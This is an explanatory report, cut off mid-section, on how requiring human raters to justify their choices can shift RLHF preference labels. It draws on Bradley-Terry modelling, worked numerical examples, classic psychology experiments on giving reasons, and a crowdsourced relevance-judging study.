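# How asking raters for reasons changes preference data, and how to measure and correct the change

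## What a preference label is meant to record, and how a demand for reasons can change it

Developers of language models train them partly on human comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one, and the developer stores the pick as a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some dataset makers also require raters to give a rationale, meaning their reasons for the label, as free text or marked excerpts. Requiring a rationale can change which response the rater picks, for better or worse, and judging which it is requires being clear about what the dataset makers wanted the label to record.

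### From picks to scores

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical collection for Nvidia. Three to five raters compared each pair of responses. They chose one of six verdicts, ranging from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or marked neither as valid. The form offered no tie because the researchers wanted raters to look harder at small differences. Raters also wrote a justification, which averaged about four sentences. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three verdicts closest to one another, and discarded the pair if those three differed widely or averaged to no preference. That left 7,118 pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 raters, and asked for 10 to 50 words of justification for each choice.

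The usual way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward r, a single number, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one unit gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. In practice, a neural network computes r, and the developer adjusts the network to minimize the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that labels can reveal only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged. The difference between A's reward and the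 other response's is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose A. Anything that changes p therefore changes the fitted reward difference, regardless of why p changed.

### Why dataset makers ask for reasons

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted data that people could interpret. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had the more ambitious aim of giving the model more to learn from. When two responses are close, a label alone provides little information, and the model may learn a wrong cue such as length. They added rationales to existing pairs and trained with direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model. In the best case, they needed only a third as much data as the ordinary version of the method. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026)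 reports a similar gain. With reasons on just a quarter of the pairs, a reward model reached an accuracy of 0.783 on a task unlike its training tasks, compared with 0.540 for a Bradley-Terry model without reasons.

The gains are not universal. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the HelpSteer2 justifications to write out a comparison before giving a verdict, and it scored 88.1 on a standard test of reward models. A version that gave only the verdict scored 90.0, and the better Bradley-Terry models scored above 92.

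Asking for reasons can change a label only when a human rater knows, before choosing, that they will have to give reasons. Just and colleagues had a language model write rationales for labels that already existed, so those rationales could not change the labels.

### The rationale effect

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar bring to preference data a notation from causal inference, potential outcomes. One writes down what a person would do under each of two treatments, although anyone can observe only one of the two. Their treatment is the pair of texts that the rater sees. The notation works just as well if the texts stay fixed and the form changes. Let L(1) be 1 if a rater would choose A under a rationale requirement, and 0 if the rater would choose B. Let L(0) stand for the same rater's choice on the same pair with no requirement. The rationale effect for that pair is then

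τ = P(L(1) = 1) − P(L(0) = 1)

with the probabilities taken over the raters the makers might have hired. The sign of τ shows which response gained. It carries no verdict on whether the labels got better. Nor can anyone compute τ from one rater, who cannot return to a pair fresh after writing about it. Estimating it takes a comparison group, the no-rationale arm, whose members label the same pairs without being asked for reasons.

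The rest of this report uses a small example with invented numbers. A tenant asks what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit. Response A is one unit warmer, and response B is one unit more factual because, for example, it gets the filing deadline right. Raters who give no reasons put a weight of 1.0 on warmth and 0.5 on facts, so the difference in reward is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 in favor of A, and A wins 62% of the time. Suppose that asking for reasons swaps the weights. The difference becomes −0.5, and A wins 38% of the time. The rationale effect on A's win rate is −24 percentage points, and a reward model that fits the labels given with reasons will score B above A. Pooling equal numbers of labels from both groups gives a 50–50 split, and a reward model that fits the pooled labels will score the two responses equally, which matches neither group's preferences.

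The same swap has a smaller effect on other pairs. If A is one unit warmer than B and equally factual, its share drops from 73% to 62%, but it still wins. If A is one unit better on both features, it wins 82% of the time under either form. The two groups can favor different responses only when one response is warmer and the other is more factual, which makes the tenant's pair a disagreement pair. An average effect over a whole dataset can hide these changes, because gains for A on some pairs offset losses on others.

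Warmth and accuracy are a realistic choice of features. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that training models for warmth raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the cause. They found that fine-tuning in a neutral tone also hurt reliability, and they blame the mismatch between training and test material. The example works whichever side is right, because it requires only that the kinder response is less accurate in some pairs and that a developer must decide which response should be preferred.

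### Why more raters do not help

The effect of asking for reasons differs from random label noise. Suppose that raters misread or misclick at random, so that a fraction ε of picks is reversed. A share p then becomes p + ε(1 − 2p). With one pick in five reversed, A's 62% falls to 57%. As long as ε is below one half, random reversals move every share towards 50% but never past it, so A remains the favorite, and a large enough panel will show this.

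A rationale effect can move the share of raters who prefer A across 50%, and then a larger panel makes the problem worse. With five raters per pair, a majority picks A 72% of the time when raters don't have to give reasons and 28% of the time when they do. With 101 raters, the figures are above 99% and below 1%. Filtering for agreement does not solve this either. Wang and colleagues raised agreement in HelpSteer2 from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is perfect, by dropping outlying verdicts and contested pairs. This removes disagreement between raters, but it cannot remove a shift they all share because they all had to write reasons.

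Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, makes the same distinction between random noise, which aggregation can handle, and errors that come from how the question is asked. In one experiment, Wu also found that label errors do more damage in close pairs. Swapping 30% of the labels before training a small reward model flipped 40% of the model's preferences when the swapped pairs had the smallest differences in reward, and 23% when they had the largest. A rationale effect is also more likely to change the winner in a close pair. A shift of one unit reverses the tenant's pair, but it lowers the chance that raters prefer a response with a three-unit lead only from 95% to 88%. Wu reversed labels artificially and did not study rationale requirements, so the experiment helps show what damage a rationale effect could do, but not how large the effect is.

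### Attention, audience and effort

One way that asking for a written reason could change a rater's choice is by shifting their attention. Some features are easy to describe, such as a wrong date, a missing step, or an ignored instruction. It is harder to explain what made a response feel kind. Raters who expect to write a reason may look for features they can easily describe, then give those features more weight because they looked for them. Psychologists had roughly this effect in mind when they asked people to explain their taste in jams and posters.

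In preference data the evidence for this is indirect. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the HelpSteer2 justifications. By its classification, 61.4% discussed correctness or completeness, 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness, and 1.4% mentioned anything like flattery of the user's views or style. Earlier research had found that style and flattery influence human judgments substantially. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their guidelines, which steered raters towards substance. They may be right, but the percentages would be the same if raters still responded to tone and then wrote about something else. The raters had also scored each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing, so they would have had a list of features to name even without being asked for reasons.

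Independent evidence casts doubt on whether written reasons record what decided a choice. Wu asked 50 people to compare responses. On some trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their selection. In 91% of these trials they did not report the switch, and many praised specific merits of the rejected text. People can evidently write a plausible reason for either response.

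*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a change in attention can change a label. Before labeling ambiguous posts for hate speech, some of its 104 raters discussed related experiences of their own with a chatbot. Their average harm rating, on a five-point scale, was 3.12, against 2.78 for the others, and the reasons they gave shifted from the literal text towards their own lives. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have partly sensed what the researchers were looking for. The result supports the idea that what comes to mind shapes the label. It supports the idea that requiring a rationale does so only by analogy, because both groups had to write at least 50 words per post.

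The second possibility is that the rater chooses the response that is easier to defend, because someone may read the rationale, perhaps a reviewer who decides who stays on the project. The rater can learn from the guidelines what counts as a defense. HelpSteer2's guidelines rank instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and don't list warmth. A reviewer would accept "B has the right deadline" but might question "A was kinder", so the rater may choose B while knowing that they liked A more. Promising raters that nobody will read their reasons should weaken this effect, but not the shift in attention.

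Asking for reasons can also make raters put in more effort. A rater who has to write about correctness has a motive to check it, and both HelpSteer projects encourage raters to search the internet for that purpose. If the requirement makes raters read to the end and check the facts, the labels improve by almost anyone's standard. Some annotation experiments report higher agreement between raters, which is consistent with greater effort, but agreement would also rise if all the raters relied on the same easily named feature.

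We cannot distinguish effort from the other two using the label shares. In a second version of the tenant example, raters care more about facts than warmth from the start, with weights of 1.5 and 1.0, but when they skim they notice only a third of B's factual advantage. The difference in reward is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and A wins 62% of the time. When asked for reasons, they read properly and notice the whole advantage. The difference becomes 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and A wins 38% of the time. These numbers are the same as in the first version, even though the requirement to give reasons changed what raters cared about in that version and helped them notice what they already cared about in this one.

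### Distortion relative to what?

To tell whether a rationale effect is a distortion, a dataset's makers have to name a target preference, the preference their labels are meant to record. Let p* be the share of raters who would choose A if every label recorded the target perfectly, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares who choose A with and without the requirement to give reasons. The effect is a justification-induced distortion if p₁ is further from p* than p₀ is. If p₁ is closer, the requirement has improved the labels.

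A preference label could be meant to record at least three things. The first is immediate liking, or which response pleases the reader on the spot. The second is considered judgment, or which response the rater would pick after checking the facts and applying the stated criteria. The HelpSteer2 guidelines come close to specifying this, with their ranked list and their advice to look things up. The third is later satisfaction, or which response the user is glad of after acting on it. These targets can favor different responses. *RLHS* (2025) compares training on immediate feedback with training on simulated hindsight, and reports that immediate feedback gave higher satisfaction at the time but lower ratings in hindsight and lower actual usefulness.

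In the first version of the tenant's case, if the target is immediate liking and raters who give no reasons express it faithfully, then p* is 62% and requiring reasons has introduced an error of 24 points. If the target is considered judgment and p* is, say, 30%, the requirement has cut the error from 32 points to 8. If the target is later satisfaction, we can't tell from the labels alone whether the requirement brought them closer to p*. A tenant who misses the deadline will wish they had read B, but one who already knew the deadline and mostly wanted sympathy may not.

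Makers need to commit to the target before they see the results, because otherwise they could call any effect an improvement.

### When there is no settled preference to distort

The account so far assumes that raters have a preference, which the requirement to give reasons then moves, reveals or overrides. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, doubt that raters always have one. Drawing on sixty years of survey research, they sort responses into four categories. A genuine preference is stable over time and across equivalent wordings. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever is salient. A non-attitude is an answer from a rater who has no view but answers because the task requires it. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a confusing scale or a rater who did not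 read the text.

Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model responses from 1 to 100. They class one rater's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" as a non-attitude. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. That answer can be read as balanced or evasive, and they attribute the gap to construction. They class a third rater's scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt as an artifact. Of 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical material differed by 15 points or more, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't represent the dataset as a whole. The classification also depends on a judgment about which texts anyone could have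 a view on.

Requiring reasons should affect each category differently, though Ghafouri and colleagues do not test this. The extra effort ought to remove some artifacts. Genuine preferences should mostly survive, since stability across ways of asking is part of what makes them genuine. A rater with no view about "Hello" will have to invent one, and if many raters choose the same convenient reason, their previously scattered labels will become consistent without reflecting a real preference. Constructed preferences are the most susceptible to change, because they depend on what is salient to the rater, and asking for reasons affects that.

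Their main diagnostics may not detect the change, because they test whether a rater gives the same answer when an item is repeated later or reworded. A rater who has to give reasons both times may be consistent and still choose differently than they would have if no reasons were required. Detecting this effect requires varying whether raters must give reasons.

Constructed preferences are also a reason not to treat the no-rationale arm as the truth. A rater who picks A in ten seconds without explanation has constructed a preference too, based on what the rater noticed in that time. Comparison with the no-rationale arm shows what the requirement changed, but whether that arm's labels are better depends on what the labels are meant to record.

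## Psychology experiments on giving reasons before choosing

Psychologists and marketing researchers were testing what happens when people explain their choices decades before anyone collected preference labels for language models. Their subjects were mostly American students, choosing among jams, college courses, posters and brands of beer. Some of the experiments were very small, but unlike most preference datasets, they had a randomly assigned comparison group that faced the same options without the same demand for reasons.

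### Jams and college courses

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each one. They had picked jams that covered a range of quality, using earlier ratings by trained tasters. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half also gave reasons, but for their choice of university major.

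They then compared each group's ranking of the jams with the experts' ranking. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in the MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, reports a correlation with the experts of 0.55 for students who had not explained their taste in jam and 0.11 for those who had. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

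The correlation would fall if writing reasons made students rate more erratically or pushed them all towards the same mediocre jam, so a lower correlation alone doesn't show which happened. Averaging ratings from more students would reduce the erratic variation but not the shared shift.

In the second study, 243 students considered courses they could take the following semester. Some analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking the courses, some evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Students in both of the first two groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think analyzing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes makes judgments more moderate, so that the options start to look alike.

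The attribute result matters for preference data because the HelpSteer2 raters scored each response on five attributes before choosing. If an experiment dropped only the written justification, all raters would still score the attributes, and any flattening caused by that scoring would remain.

The two studies show that giving reasons made choices worse only if expert opinion is a good measure of quality. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching page about the jam study, treats expert ratings as an objective criterion of quality. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, were more doubtful about the earlier work, although they included Wilson and Schooler, who had conducted it. They ask what the harm is if experts prefer one brand and we prefer another. They also note that the "expert opinion" on courses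 consisted of student evaluations. These are arguably a better guide than a professional taster's ratings, since the students had presumably taken the courses, but they still describe what other people liked.

So comparing raters with experts can show that asking for reasons distorted the ratings only if the data is meant to capture expert judgment. If the data is meant to record what raters themselves enjoy, the jam study shows that asking for reasons changed the ratings, but not whether it made them worse.

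### Posters to take home

Wilson and colleagues responded by judging each choice by how satisfied the chooser later was with it. They recruited 43 female undergraduates at the University of Virginia for course credit or $5. Each sat alone, about three meters from five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and had done well in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had done much worse: a cartoon of animals in a hot air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break".

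The reasons group had half a page per poster to describe why they liked or disliked it. The control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire about their major, their choice of university and their career plans. Everyone then rated the posters. Finally, as a surprise gift, the experimenter let each woman take home whichever poster she liked best.

In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) in the reasons group. The rationale effect on choosing a painting was therefore about −32 percentage points, but the sample is too small to estimate the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts is about −53 to −7 points. If one more woman in the control group had chosen a cat picture, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level on the test the researchers used.

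The researchers took several steps to keep the women from feeling observed. They told the reasons group that the questionnaire was only for organizing their thoughts and that they would not have to hand it in. When the experimenter came back, she said nobody needed the pages and dropped them in a trash can. The pages must have been retrieved later, because the researchers analyzed them. The women put their ratings through a slot in a covered box. They chose their posters while alone in the room, from bins of rolled-up copies with only the blank side showing, and the researchers later worked out the choices by counting the copies left.

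These precautions separate the effect of introspection from the effect of worrying about a reviewer, which are mixed together in an ordinary labeling project. The women in the poster study had no reviewer to satisfy, so if their choices still changed, introspection can change a choice without pressure to look sensible to someone else. The precautions could not remove a private wish to be consistent. A woman who had just written three nice things about a cat poster might have felt some pull to like it.

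One group wrote about the posters and the other wrote about college, so the groups also differed in how long they studied the posters. Longer looking could by itself have changed the choices. Wilson and colleagues cite other experiments that make this less likely, in which people who focused on their feelings without trying to explain them did not show the same disruption. A control group that described the posters without evaluating them would have been a better test.

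At the end of the semester, another experimenter, who did not know each woman's group, phoned the women and reached 40 of the 43. The calls came an average of 25 days after the experiment, except for the first eight subjects, who were called after about six months. The experimenter asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a standardized scale, satisfaction averaged 0.26 in the control group and −0.26 in the reasons group (p = 0.02). Leaving out the eight late calls made almost no difference.

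Just before choosing, the reasons group rated the poster they were about to take as highly as the control group rated theirs. If the target preference is immediate liking, those ratings show no problem. The reasons group was less satisfied weeks later, but this counts as a distortion only for a dataset meant to record later satisfaction.

### How reasons could displace a preference

In the mechanism that Wilson and colleagues propose, a person reacts to a picture as a whole, giving its features weights that she could not fully report. When she has to explain her reaction, she gives reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. Someone who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that a few of the colors are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. If her reasons conflict with her reaction, she adopts the attitude they imply and chooses based on it. After she takes the poster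 home and stops explaining it to herself, she goes back to seeing pictures the way she usually does, but she has already chosen the wrong poster.

The women's reasons fit the early part of this account. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. The cats and the balloon were easier to praise, even though women who didn't have to explain themselves overwhelmingly preferred the paintings. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated at 0.93 with her ratings and at 0.58 with her choice. The two groups chose different posters, which shouldn't have happened if the women were just writing down reasons for what they already liked. The correlations alone can't rule out that explanation.

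Other experiments also support the idea that people cannot fully report why they like things. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) secretly swapped the jam or tea that shoppers had just chosen. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Wu found a similar result with swapped AI responses. These experiments don't show that explaining a choice beforehand would have changed it.

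Evidence for the last step, the return of the old weights, is thinner. Nobody asked the women to rank all five posters again after a few weeks. If regret comes from choosing by temporary weights, it should be concentrated among the women who took a humorous poster, and they were the least satisfied, at −0.45. But women in the reasons group who took a painting were also less satisfied than control subjects who took one, at −0.10 against 0.23, although the proposed account gives them little to regret. These subgroups are tiny and were formed by the women's own choices, so the comparison can't refute the mechanism. Wilson and colleagues say the mechanism needs more direct verification.

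They expect giving reasons to change preferences only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with the initial reaction. Few people would be misled by explaining why they like a can opener, because there are only a few plausible reasons and those are probably the real ones. Even a wrong reason does no harm if it agrees with the initial reaction.

Knowledge should help for a similar reason. People who know a subject well tend to hold consistent beliefs about it, so whichever belief comes to mind will probably support their original view. In an earlier experiment on political attitudes, Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found that analyzing reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not those of knowledgeable people. In the poster study, the researchers grouped the women by how many art courses they had taken, leaving out those for whom they lacked this information.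 Average liking, on a scale from 1 to 9, was as follows.

| Art courses taken | Type of poster | Control group | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Paintings | 7.39 | 5.56 |
| Fewer | Humorous | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| More | Paintings | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| More | Humorous | 4.17 | 4.97 |

Giving reasons reversed the average preference among women with little training in art, and changed it much less among the others. The evidence that knowledge protects people from this effect is weak, because there were only 35 women across the four groups and the test of whether the effect differed by knowledge gave p = 0.10. Knowledge also made no detectable difference to which poster the women took. These results are a good reason to record raters' expertise in a labeling experiment, but they don't justify assuming that experts are immune.

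### Choosing for an audience

The experiments in *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) test the other pressure on a rater, the wish to choose something defensible. Some subjects expected that they might have to defend their choices later, whereas subjects in the poster study had no audience. Simonson's subjects did not write reasons before each choice.

He studied two effects that arise when a shopper considers three options. The attraction effect occurs when adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose one beer costs $1.90 and has a quality rating of 65, and another costs $2.80 and is rated 75. Nobody should want a third beer that costs $2.20 and is also rated 65, because the $1.90 beer is just as good and cheaper. But adding the third beer gives the shopper a reason to choose the $1.90 beer, which is now clearly better than one of the alternatives.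 The compromise effect occurs when an option becomes more popular because it is in the middle, such as a calculator with 24 functions when the alternatives have 16 and 32.

Simonson reasoned that both effects should grow when people have to justify their choices to others whose tastes they don't know. Someone with different tastes may reject the argument that quality matters more than price, but the fact that one beer is cheaper than another of equal quality doesn't depend on taste.

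After a pilot with 147 students, he ran the main experiment with 372 students on marketing courses at three universities. He promised one group complete confidentiality. He told the other group that the class would receive a booklet listing everyone's choices by name, and that they might have to justify theirs. The warning was only moderately effective. On a scale from 0 to 10, students who received it rated the likelihood of having to justify their choices at 4.20, compared with 2.19 in the confidential group.

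The attraction effect did grow among students who expected to justify their choices. In the confidential group, 26% chose the $1.90 beer when the third beer made its rival look better, and 42% chose it when the third beer made it look better, a swing of 16 points. In the justification group, the figures were 11% and 44%, a swing of 33 points. Across the two beers and two cars he tested, the swing was on average 17 points larger in the justification group. In a statistical model that also accounted for how much each student valued the attributes, being clearly better than another option multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 3.2 in the confidential group and about 5 in the justification group.

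The abstract claims that the compromise effect was stronger too, but the evidence for that is mixed. Expecting to justify a choice strengthened the effect in the pilot. In the main experiment, middle options gained 17.5 points on average, and expecting to justify a choice added only 2.6 points to that gain, which was not statistically significant. Simonson suggests that the threat of having to justify a choice was too weak at two of the universities, and at his own, where it was stronger, the difference was significant. Another possible reason comes from his study in which 100 students predicted how a class would react to various choices. They expected less criticism of middle options but did not find them easier to justify, and some described people who habitually pick the middle as "wishy washy".

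Most preference labels compare two responses, so neither effect can occur in its standard form. Either could occur if raters see three or more responses at once, where a poor response might make them more likely to choose a similar but better one. The results for students who saw only two products are more relevant to ordinary pairs. Of the students who expected to justify their choices, 73% chose the better, more expensive beer, compared with 64% of the other students, and 44% chose a smoother car over a more economical one, compared with 33%. These differences are consistent with people choosing what will impress others. But each group had only about 60 students, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

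Simonson also has evidence that more thought does not always mean better choices. He asked 23 graduate students to think aloud, and analyzed the 21 who managed it. When they had not first declared one attribute more important and picked the option that clearly beat another, they tended to deliberate longer. Yet only 39% of those choices matched the priorities they had stated beforehand, compared with more than 80% of the others. Harder decisions may take longer, so the deliberation may not have caused the mismatch. Simonson acknowledges contrary findings by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found in experiments that people were less overconfident when they had to answer to an audience whose views they did not know.

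### Replication and criticism

Newell and Shanks criticize the jam study on two grounds. First, the students' reasons and ratings may have matched closely because the students wanted to look consistent, if they thought the experimenters would compare the two. Second, most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so the flavors may have blurred together and left them relying on whatever was easy to remember. In an early version, students who explained each jam straight after tasting it gave rankings that agreed better with the experts', but there were only five such students, and Newell and Shanks don't put much weight on the result.

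The poster study partly addresses both complaints. The experimenter threw away the women's reasons before they rated anything, and the posters were in the room while the women wrote, so they didn't have to compare the five posters from memory. The women may still have privately wanted to be consistent, but this hardly matters to a dataset maker, because the label changes whether a rater is persuaded by her reasons or feels bound by them.

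Newell and Shanks are critics of this literature. *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of their book, describes it as a challenge to the popular claim that unconscious processes explain much of human judgment. They dislike the jam study partly because of the ideas others have based on it, especially the theory that people choose better after being distracted from a decision. An early experiment on that theory found that 60% of distracted people chose the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of people who had deliberated. A later experiment with almost 400 participants found no benefit from distraction.

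We can learn little about rationales from that failure. In the car experiments, people in the deliberating group had to think about details they could no longer see, and the main aim was not to test whether explaining a preference changes it. But one criticism of the experiments also applies to studies of rationales. The experimenters decided which car was best, sometimes by treating cupholders as no less important than fuel economy. When Newell and Shanks and others asked people how much each attribute mattered to them, most had chosen the car that fitted their own priorities, however they had made the decision. Anyone who scores choices using someone else's weights may therefore mistake a difference in taste for an error.

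The evidence from the reasons experiments is broad but not very independent. Besides the studies of jams, courses and posters, Wilson and colleagues cite a series of studies in which analyzing reasons changed attitudes or made them worse predictors of later behavior, but Wilson is an author of most of these. Newell and Shanks, who criticize the jam study, cite no attempt to repeat it. Schooler reported a related finding, that describing a face in words makes it harder to recognize, but he has noted that later studies found a smaller effect than his original one. The poster result may well shrink in the same way. The poster study had only 43 subjects, so an effect had to be large to be noticed, and the published figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

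The attraction effect has been easier to find, but mostly with products described by a couple of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, point out that people shopping for a television look at the picture instead of comparing two quality scores. They list only five studies that found the effect with less stylized choices. Judging a page of prose is much more like looking at the picture than comparing scores.

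### From posters to AI responses

The proposed mechanism could apply to some AI responses, but probably not to all of them. When a rater judges whether code runs, the reasons that are easy to give are also the ones that should count, so asking for them may change nothing, or may lead the rater to run the code. Condolence messages are more like the Monet posters, because a rater can easily write that one message is longer or mentions the funeral arrangements, but may struggle to explain why the other is more comforting. If the poster result carries over, requiring reasons should most distort ratings of responses like these when the dataset is meant to record what readers like.

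Raters of text have some advantages over people tasting jam. They can reread both responses while they write, so memory should matter less. Because the material is already in words, they can also quote the sentence that bothered them. Many raters have written guidelines, which the students did not, and these may supply better reasons than the ones that would otherwise come to mind. But raters also learn from the guidelines what a reviewer wants to hear. Simonson expected people to use safe, factual arguments when they didn't know their audience's tastes, and to follow those tastes when they did. A rater with a ranked list of criteria knows the reviewer's tastes, so having an audience should push their choices towards the list.

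The women in the poster study also explained themselves only once, whereas a professional rater may write hundreds of rationales. With practice, raters might get better at noticing what matters, or they might settle into a few stock reasons and make choices that fit them. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which analyzing reasons on four separate occasions changed attitudes about as much as doing it once, but four occasions are too few to show much about what happens after hundreds.

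The numbers from these experiments should not be assumed to hold for preference data. Five jams and five posters are too few to show how giving reasons affects choices among jams and posters in general, let alone among paragraphs of advice. An experimenter who replaced the cat posters with three dull landscapes might have found no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. A labeling experiment therefore needs many pairs of responses as well as many raters, and it should include pairs where the better response is hard to explain.

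The timing of the label makes the problem worse here than it was for the women with the posters, who could take the poster down if their old preferences returned. A rater submits the label right after thinking up reasons, when those reasons should have the most influence, and then moves on to the next pair. The developer trains the reward model on that choice, even if the rater would have gone back to preferring the other response a week later.

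## Experiments on annotators and AI judges, with and without required reasons

In the experiment closest to a real labeling project, paid workers judged web pages with and without a requirement to give a rationale. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) expands on an earlier report of this experiment, *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), so the two count as one piece of evidence.

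### Copying out the evidence

The workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each read a search query, a description of what the searcher wanted, and a web page, then rated the page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task, workers gave only this rating. In the other, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported it. If the text didn't support the rating, perhaps because a picture did, they could type a fixed phrase instead, which they did about 10% of the time.

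The researchers collected five ratings of each of 700 pages in each version, paying five cents per rating. They compared only the ratings, not the excerpts, and reduced each rating to relevant or not relevant. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if workers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. They measured accuracy against expert judgments from TREC, a search engine evaluation program run by the US standards agency NIST.

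| Version | Agreement (kappa) | Single worker correct | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 0.61 | 65% | 84% |
| Copied excerpt | 0.79 | 80% | 92% |

When the researchers kept TREC's distinction between relevant and highly relevant pages, copying excerpts raised a single worker's accuracy from 47% to 64%. The combined judgments of three workers who copied excerpts were right almost 90% of the time, more often than those of five workers who didn't.

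Requiring excerpts also added little time, at least for practiced workers. In a pilot, people who had completed 20 or more tasks took an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. Times for the two versions also converged in the main study. Workers with this much practice made up only 8% of the workforce, although they did about half the work, and the time for the excerpt version fell more slowly as workers gained practice. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, marking the telling phrases in movie reviews doubled labeling time.

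The published agreement and accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. With excerpts, 20% of individual ratings were wrong, but only 8% of majority votes were, so at least 12% of all ratings must have been wrong votes on pages where the majority was right. An outvoted rating disagrees with at least three of the other four, so at least 18% of all pairs of ratings must have disagreed. That limits kappa to about 0.64, well below the published 0.79. The same arithmetic gives a limit of about 0.43 without excerpts. The researchers determined the majority votes on the four-point scale before reducing it to two categories, which loosens the limits, but not enough to allow 0.79. Agreement and accuracy were both higher with excerpts, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

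### Who took the longer task?

The researchers call their comparison A/B testing, but they do not report randomly assigning workers to the two versions. They opened the tasks to anyone on the platform, without screening, and an average of 415 people worked on each version. Workers could look at a task before deciding whether to do it for five cents.

The pilot paid ten cents for the excerpt version and five for the other. The main study paid five cents for both because practiced workers had completed them at about the same speed. McDonnell and colleagues presented equal pay simply as a way to hold payment constant. Kutlu and colleagues caution that some workers may have expected the excerpt version to take longer, or found that it did, and so avoided, abandoned or rushed it.

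The published accuracy figures could arise solely because careless workers avoided the excerpt version. Suppose that careful workers are right 80% of the time in either version, and that careless workers click at random and are right half the time. If careless workers supplied half the ratings in the plain version and none in the excerpt version, accuracy would be 65% in the plain version and 80% in the excerpt version. The requirement would have raised accuracy by 15 points without changing how anyone rated. Half is a high share for random clicking, so avoidance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but a smaller imbalance could explain part of it.

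Why the labels improved may not matter to someone buying them, but it matters for estimating a rationale effect, because that effect is the change in what the same raters would choose if required to give reasons.

The researchers checked whether more experienced workers had gravitated to the excerpt version, using the 43% of the data that remained after a data loss. Experienced workers did about three-quarters of the tasks in both versions. Accuracy was also higher with excerpts in both groups, rising from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones. Experience therefore doesn't explain the difference, but more careful workers may still have gravitated to the excerpt version.

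Another result suggests that the requirement mainly reduced careless work. When the researchers replaced the majority vote with a statistical method that gives less weight to unreliable workers, the accuracy of five plain ratings rose from 84% to 86%. The accuracy of five ratings with excerpts did not improve, presumably because they contained less careless work to discount. Careless workers may have stayed away or started reading the pages. Either way, a project that already vets its raters should expect a smaller gain from requiring excerpts.

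### Agreement is not validity

The rise in kappa is not in itself an improvement. If a share p of raters would choose response A, the chance that two random raters agree is p² + (1 − p)², which does not depend on the target share, p*.

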